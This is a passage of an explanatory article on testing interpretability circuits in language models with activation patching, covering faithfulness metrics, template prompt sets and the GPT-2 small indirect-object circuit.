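# Testing whether a discovered circuit is the one a language model uses: small prompt sets and activation patching

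## What a circuit claim says and how activation patching tests it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside the network lead to a prediction, and much of it consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, usually a narrow one. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary" rather than "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and attributed the model's success at it to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

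Researchers can test a circuit claim by pausing the model's computation, changing some of the numbers in it and letting the rest run. The standard technique is activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation (the output of some component) in one run with the activation from another run and measure the change in the model's output. The prompts typically come from templates, with names and objects filled in at random.

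### A language model as a graph

GPT-2 small splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then go through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, for example from "Mary" to the final "to". An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

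Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. The input to a head in layer 9 is therefore a sum with a separate term for every earlier component. This lets us draw the model as a graph, where each component is a node and each term in such a sum is an edge from an earlier component to a later one. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

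The graph's level of detail varies, and some researchers draw a node for each neuron, others for each head at each token position. Wang and colleagues used heads at token positions, and their circuit contains 1.1% of the possible nodes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represented GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, their search algorithm kept 68 of those edges.

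A test also needs a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. On the IOI task this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

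Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because a component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change it. They also point out that components add to logits, whereas the effect on a probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. One weakness of the logit difference is that it can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell, which may happen when a patch simply damages the model.

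### Three runs

A patching experiment uses two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour. The counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, is the same except that the information that determines the behaviour is missing or different. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs it again on one prompt, replacing a chosen activation with its saved value from the other.

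Suppose the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John above, and the counterfactual prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". The experimenter patches the output of one attention head and records the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in every run. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Head's output taken from | Mary's logit | John's logit | Difference |
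|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | counterfactual | counterfactual | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Patched (noising) | clean | counterfactual | 14.0 | 13.4 | 0.6 |
| Patched (denoising) | counterfactual | clean | 12.3 | 14.7 | −2.4 |

Noising means putting counterfactual activations into a clean run. Here it moves the difference from 3.0 to 0.6, which is 40% of the distance between the two unpatched runs. Denoising means putting clean activations into a counterfactual run, and here it covers only 10% of the same distance. A mismatch like this can arise when the head has an effect only in combination with another component. Noising the head breaks the combination, but denoising it restores only one of the two components. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to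 restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that raises the logits of names in general would have nearly the same output on both prompts, so swapping one output for the other would change almost nothing, even if the model could not produce a name without that head.

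Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" with probability 3.1% and "she" with probability 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it had taken for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is that component's indirect effect. Relatively few components carried most of the effect. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas nobody in medicine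 can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a location in a network plays the role of a variable in an algorithm specified by the researcher. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name instead of using a counterfactual prompt, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. Because it restores clean states, this is a denoising experiment. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state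 in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

### What to put in, and where

Ablation is overwriting an activation to remove the information in it. The three common replacements are zeros (zero ablation), the activation's average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation), and its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Noising with a counterfactual prompt is therefore a resample ablation.

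Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on an activation's usual average as a fixed offset. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. This average keeps what is constant across the reference set, such as the fact that a name stands at a certain position, but loses what varies, such as which name it is. However, an average may be a value the model never produces. Resampling avoids this by using activations from a real counterfactual input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that components then only take values they would actually have on some input.

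The experimenter also has to decide which later components receive the patched output. Node patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. Edge patching changes it for only one later component, while the others still receive the original. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, patches the connection from one component to chosen later ones and leaves its other effects unchanged.

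The narrower interventions can distinguish cases that look identical under node patching. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and a later head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output has an effect in the second case but not in the first.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to whole routes from input to output. Their toy network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the residual stream, so that the output for an input x is

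f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input occurs four times in this expression, once for each route: through both layers, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, and through neither. Giving every occurrence its own copy of the input yields

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The experimenter can now set x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the clean one, which patches only the route through both layers. But the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left such tests out of their experiments because they are often intractable in practice.

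### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers patch one component at a time mainly to search for a circuit. To test a finished circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it at once and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's output under a stated metric. Two formulas for faithfulness are in use. Let m(M) be the mean logit difference of the full model, m(C) that of the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and m(∅) that of the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated).

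Plain ratio: m(C) / m(M)

Normalised: (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit scores 87% on the plain ratio. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the normalised formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to credit a circuit only with what it adds to the fully ablated model. Mean ablation leaves general information about the task in place, and that information alone may produce part of the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the formula, with mean ablation.

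The two scores can differ considerably. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0 and a circuit has 2.4 (invented numbers again). The plain ratio is 80%. If the empty circuit scores 1.5, perhaps because the right answers in the prompt set are more common words than the wrong ones, the normalised score is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. A circuit that contributed nothing would then still get 50% on the plain ratio, but 0 on the normalised score. If the empty circuit scores 0, as expected when the ablation has erased all information about which name is which, the formulas agree. If the ablation uses activations from prompts with the opposite answer, the empty circuit may score −3.0, and the normalised score for the same 2.4 is 5.4 / 6.0, or 90%. In a real experiment m(C) would also shift with the ablation, so readers need to know both the formula and the replacement values to interpret a percentage.

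Either formula can give a score outside the range from 0 to 100%. A circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit. Whether that is a good result depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers use "faithfulness" to mean both finding the parts that help performance and finding all the parts that affect it in either direction. A measure of distance suits the second goal better. Conmy and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's and the model's complete output distributions, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) covers such cases with a general definition, the similarity between the circuit's and the model's behaviour on each example, averaged over the task's dataset.

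### Three different claims

People who say that a circuit "explains" a behaviour may mean that its parts are enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested, that the model relies on those parts, or that the parts carry out a particular algorithm. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour survives, or mostly survives, when the experimenter removes everything else. The claim covers only the prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and they warn that an approximation that is accurate on one dataset will not generally carry over to another. The claim is also limited to the ablation used, because under mean ablation the circuit still receives whatever information the averages preserve, without having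 to compute it.

To test whether the model relies on the circuit, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this as a necessity test, in which a low score for the rest of the model is evidence that the circuit is necessary. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. Each would pass a sufficiency test, yet the model could lose either one and still do the task. A head can also be necessary without being sufficient, if every route to the answer passes through it but it can't do the task alone.

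A model can also have more than one sufficient circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of the open Pythia family, varying how common the prompts' tokens were. The circuits contained different edges but worked on one another's prompts. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the different circuits computed different things.

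The claim about the algorithm goes furthest. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues propose that the heads identify the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. A high faithfulness score cannot establish that the heads follow this procedure, because they might reach the same answer by another one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that finding the parts that matter for a behaviour "does not consider what computations they perform".

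Geiger and colleagues designed the interchange intervention for this purpose. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at a certain internal location and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but inserts the activation that location had on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A single match proves little, because if the location held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) in place of (4, 5, 6), the two hypotheses predict 12 and 15, so the experiment can distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues require the match to hold for every pair of inputs. A computer can check all million pairs when the inputs are three single-digit numbers, but nobody can check every pair of English sentences, so the result for a language model depends on which prompts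 the experimenter picks.

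## How a purpose-built prompt set is made and what it can isolate

Researchers usually write prompts by filling in a template rather than taking text from the internet. Patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, and internet text, though more natural, rarely comes in such pairs. With a template, the experimenter can also fix the right answer in advance and block shortcuts that would lead to it.

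### Three prompt sets

For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", which the model should complete with [A]. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word that fills a slot is a single token. The answer has to be one token because the logit difference compares scores for the next token only. The other slots need single tokens so that all prompts from a template have the same length. If one place name were two tokens, every later word would shift by one position, and an activation copied by position would go to the wrong word.

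In the template above, the subject's name comes first, an order researchers call BABA. The set also contains ABBA versions, with the first two names swapped. With BABA prompts alone, a model could get every answer right by repeating the second name, and the prompts could not distinguish that rule from the proposed one of outputting the name that occurs only once.

The counterfactual prompts use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Mean ablation uses activations averaged over these same prompts. In an ordinary IOI prompt one name always occurs twice, so an average over such prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

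*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses a single template. GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. "War" is one of 120 nouns used in the template, all for things that can have a duration. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common years such as 1700, so in ordinary text "17" is never followed by a separate "00". Hanna and colleagues left out all single-token years. They also left out the highest and lowest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. In the counterfactual prompt, the start year ends in 01, here 1701. A component that raises the scores of all years after the start year will therefore also raise the scores of years between 1701 and 1732, which are wrong answers to the clean prompt.

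The docstring task uses computer code. A docstring is a description of a Python function that often lists the function's arguments in order, and the model has to supply the next argument's name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give a template that produces prompts like this one:

```
def check(self, green, table, price, order, title, wind):
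    """sound river

    :param price: cloud paper
    :param order: winter road
    :param
```

The answer is "title", which follows "order" in the top line. The extra arguments keep the model from finding the answer by easier methods. A model that counted lines would choose the third argument after "self", which is "price". Eliminating the arguments that already have a description would leave four candidates. The counterfactual prompt replaces "title" in the top line with a random word. The model is a transformer with four layers and no MLPs. It answers 56% of the prompts correctly, with a mean logit difference of only 0.5.

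### What a pair of prompts can isolate

Patching reveals only what responds to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If the counterfactual is the same phrase in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that process the landmark. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, patching finds what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

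Two sentences that differ only in the word the model has to predict can't be used for patching, because the text before that word is identical. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models predict whether a person or a thing should come next. An existing collection has this problem, since it pairs sentences like "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". Punzo and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that differ in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with a thing.

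An IOI prompt offers more options because the experimenter can change the names, their order or the repetition. Wang and colleagues used such changes to study the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the subject's name. These heads might pass on which name or which position to avoid. To separate the two possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts and replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on various counterfactual prompts. The table shortens each prompt to its three names, so the clean prompt appears as "Mary and John … John".

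| Counterfactual | What changes for the subject | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | name (a new one) | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | name (the two exchanged) | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | position of the first mention | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | name and position | −3.16 |

"John and Mary … John" has the same right answer as the clean prompt, but patching from it makes the model prefer the wrong name. On that prompt the heads signal that later heads should avoid the first name's position, which in the clean prompt belongs to "Mary". The last row could not have revealed this, because its counterfactual changes the name and the position together. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the unpatched logit difference:

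logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed signal. The name variable is 0 for an unrelated name.

Replacing only the last name with a new one ("Mary and John … Alice") keeps the original names in place but removes the repetition, so the patch finds components that respond to the repetition. Using three new names changes both the names and the repetition, so patching can reveal nearly everything that matters for the task but cannot show which component does what. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring and, to confirm a finished circuit, a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

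Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of replacement names matters by patching GPT-2 small's heads one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the subject's second mention with the other name and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers but no S-Inhibition heads.

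Sometimes every available counterfactual isolates only part of the computation being studied. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B resolves the pronoun in sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Patching between prompts with different gender stereotypes would isolate the part of the computation that responds to gender bias. They wanted the whole computation, so they used mean ablation over 16 prompts with all four combinations of pronoun and stereotype.

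### Noise or new words, logits or probabilities

Meng and colleagues used random noise instead of a second prompt in their study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and compared noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replaced subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

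This weakens the evidence that factual recall is concentrated in those layers, although Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory. Noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. Restoring several layers together also contributes to high peaks. In the factual experiments, the joint effect at its peak was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

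Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because it produces activations unlike any the model had in training. In their evidence from the IOI task, the name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object on clean prompts. Replacing a name keeps this pattern but swaps the names' roles, whereas adding noise makes the heads divide their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference in prompts with a replaced name but only 49% of it in prompts with noise, so the same heads would look about half as important with noise. On the greater-than task, the two methods detected mostly different heads, and the results from replacement agreed better with earlier work.

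A comparison of the logit difference with the probability of the right answer found that measuring probability can miss two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the right name's score. Replacing the subject's second mention lowers the right name's probability to 0.03 before any patching, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two heads went undetected because it lowered it by only 0.022. With three new names, the probability starts at 0.0005, and both heads went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and measuring it detected both heads in each case.

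Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words, rather than adding noise, whenever suitable replacements exist, and measuring the logit difference. They only restored clean activations in corrupted runs, so their comparison does not show how noise and replacement differ when corrupted activations are patched into clean runs. Punzo and colleagues follow both recommendations, but their prompts have no single right answer, so they take the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people and subtract the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

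### Controls to build in from the start

Before looking for a circuit, researchers should confirm that the model can do the task. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher score than the subject on 99.3% of IOI prompts. On 10,000 greater-than prompts, Hanna and colleagues found that it gives years after the start year 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest. A model that always answered "99" would do even better on this measure without using the start year, so they also subtracted the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. This difference averaged 6.0 percentage points, compared with 0 for a model that always gives the same answer.

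Punzo and colleagues started with 20,000 pairs. They kept the 16,305 whose sentences another language model rated as plausible, and of those, the 9,532 in which the slot words were single tokens for all four models they studied. Each model preferred a person after one prompt and a thing after the other in only 45 to 50% of these pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. After that, they used only the successful pairs. This is common practice, but they acknowledge that the circuits therefore cannot explain the models' errors.

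Researchers should also test a circuit on prompts that they did not use to find it. Punzo and colleagues used 500 pairs for the search and the rest for the evaluation, but both groups combine the same nouns and verbs. The researchers suggest that splits with no shared words would be a stronger test. For the IOI task, that would mean reserving some names, objects and templates for the evaluation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out that the version of the IOI set they used has only eight objects, and that the circuit may do much worse on other objects. A reliable bound on the worst 1% of cases also takes about a thousand prompts.

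Another control is to include prompts that contain the usual cue but have a different correct answer. "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" should continue with a number below 32, but GPT-2 small predicts a larger one, and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit as before. The model makes the same mistake on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7". The circuit therefore doesn't activate only when a larger number is correct. The original template could not have revealed this, because a larger number is always correct in it.

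Finally, some prompt edits should have no effect when their activations are patched in. Wang and colleagues lengthened the beginnings of their prompts while keeping the distance between the subject's two mentions the same. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from these prompts left the logit difference at 3.57, compared with 3.56 without the patch. They also tested the earlier heads that supply the position signal. Patching these heads from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-Inhibition heads did, while patching them from prompts with other names at the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. Without such checks, a large effect might only mean that any activation from another prompt disrupts the model.

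Wang and colleagues tried to mislead the model by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name. They also tested an added sentence with the subject's name instead. In that case the model preferred the wrong name on 0.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without any added sentence, so the added length did not cause the errors seen when the indirect object's name was repeated.

### Prompts of different lengths

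Real texts usually differ in length, so many automatic search methods add up an edge's effects over all positions in the prompt. Haklay and colleagues show that this can hide important edges, because an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0. To measure the problem on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they ranked all edges twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, whereas lists from different samples of prompts differed by 3.9%. Summing can also rank an edge with a small effect at every position above one with a large effect at a single position.

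To keep positions separate, the experimenter must know which positions correspond across prompts. The greater-than prompts all have the same structure, so the tenth token always has the same role. Wang and colleagues instead marked a few tokens by hand in each template, such as the two mentions of the subject. Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that cover the whole prompt in a fixed order. A span can contain any number of tokens, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject.

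The search scores every edge between token positions in each prompt, adds up the scores within each pair of spans, and averages these sums over the prompts. This gives one graph for the whole set, with a single position per span. The experimenter chooses a circuit in this graph, maps its edges back to the corresponding token-level edges in each prompt, and ablates all the others. On the greater-than task, circuits that distinguish positions were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

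The fixed order is a serious restriction. ABBA and BABA prompts need separate schemas because the indirect object and the subject's first mention change places. One schema could cover both if a single span contained both names, but that would mix the two names' signals. A schema also can't fix a task that doesn't suit the model's tokenizer. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so a greater-than prompt that ends in "17" is in a format unfamiliar to the model, and its accuracy on such prompts is 0%.

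Writing schemas by hand takes time, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them from sample prompts. For the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span, although the answer depends on the last two, and this made small circuits less faithful. When they also showed Claude which tokens most influenced the prediction of the model under study, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. On the IOI task in Llama-3-8B they were slightly more faithful, possibly because the human schema was designed for GPT-2 small.

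## The indirect-object circuit and its original tests

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small completes an IOI prompt by identifying the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removing every name that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains. They attribute these three steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sort these heads into seven classes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most replicated task in the field and compares the heads its search methods find with these classes.

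Four positions in the prompt matter for the explanation. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they are the indirect object "Mary" (IO), the first and second mentions of the subject "John" (S1 and S2), and the final "to" (END). Heads are numbered by layer and by index within the layer, both counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Proposed role |
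|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | copy information about the subject one position forward |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signal that the name is repeated, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
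| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

### Searching backwards from the logits

The table follows the order of the layers, but the search went the other way. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They used path patching at every stage. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they did the following:

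1. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on the same prompt with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both runs.
2. They ran the IOI prompt again with the chosen head's output taken from the other prompt, while holding every other head at its saved IOI value.
3. They recorded the change in the logit difference.

No other head can respond to the patch in step 2, so the change comes only from the chosen head. The MLPs do respond, so a head's effect through an MLP also counts as direct. When the target was a later head instead of the logits, they saved the input that this head would have received in step 2. They then inserted it into another run, in which everything after the target responded normally. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

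Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

A large effect shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues looked at where the first three heads attend. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions up to that point, and gives more attention to those that match better. Its output is the sum of their values, weighted by attention. At END, the three heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. Over 500 prompts, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

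This fits the idea that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, but the correlation comes from IOI prompts only, so the researchers also tested the heads' weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. They then converted the result into logits, as if the head had attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The copy score doesn't depend on whether a head attends to the right name in an IOI prompt, so it is separate evidence for the copying half of the claim.

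Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score, calculated with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found that, across ordinary text, 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier components predict and that has already appeared.

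The name movers can copy any name, so Wang and colleagues next asked why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on queries and keys, and the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated and a head can't use later words. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries at END, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the paths from all four heads to those queries at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to "Mary", which is why the four are called S-Inhibition heads.

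These heads send two signals, one for the subject's name and a stronger one for the position of its first mention. The counterfactual prompts with exchanged names and positions separated these signals. Together, the two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

### How the model detects the repeated name

The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, with an average attention of 0.51, and not to S1. Yet their output contains information about S1's position. Some earlier head must have written that information at S2, and the S-Inhibition heads must read it through their values. Path patching to these values identified four heads in two groups.

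Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, which is "went" in the example. The second pattern is typical of induction heads, which researchers had already found in other models. When a text contains A, then B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's score as the next token. It relies on an earlier head that has written information about A at B's position. Wang and colleagues searched for such heads by path patching to the induction heads' keys at the token after S1, and found 2.2 and 4.11, the previous token heads.

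In ordinary text, this mechanism helps the model continue a repeated phrase. Continuing the phrase doesn't help in the IOI task, because the right answer is not "went". Wang and colleagues propose that the S-Inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate its first mention.

They checked these three classes outside the task by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head's attention there can only reflect repetition and position. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. The two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that most raised the score of the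 correct next token.

The evidence is weaker for the remaining three heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. They act on the S-Inhibition heads' keys, and the researchers call them "fuzzy" because they spread their attention over several tokens. Head 5.8 gives the token after S1 less than 0.1 of its attention. Head 0.10 did not show up as a duplicate token head on the random sequences. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to the earlier mention when a name is repeated.

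Wang and colleagues concluded that the position signal starts in the duplicate token and induction heads, because patching those heads from prompts with altered positions had nearly the same effect as patching the S-Inhibition heads. They did not work out what the signal consists of, and called this one of the most interesting directions for further work. They expected it to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2, because the logit difference did not change when they lengthened the beginning of the prompt and kept that distance constant.

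Their experiments could not distinguish this explanation from another, because exchanging the first two names changes the distance between S1 and S2 and also moves S1 to the other side of the word "and". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the position relative to "and" is what matters. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split an activation into a few parts that people can interpret. Three of these parts in layer 5 affected the logit difference, and all three responded to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

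To test the idea without the autoencoders, Kissane and colleagues patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 from prompts with new names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between S1 and S2. The only thing they kept the same was which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zero-ablating the same outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept just 43%. These results are evidence against a distance signal, which the first patch would have destroyed and the second preserved. The drop to 43% is also evidence against a signal that means only "the second name in the sentence", since that would have survived both patches.

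### The backup name movers

Several heads in the circuit seem to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any others. They ablated all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path-patching search in the ablated model, the main contributors were now heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly before. The negative name movers also lowered it less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it.

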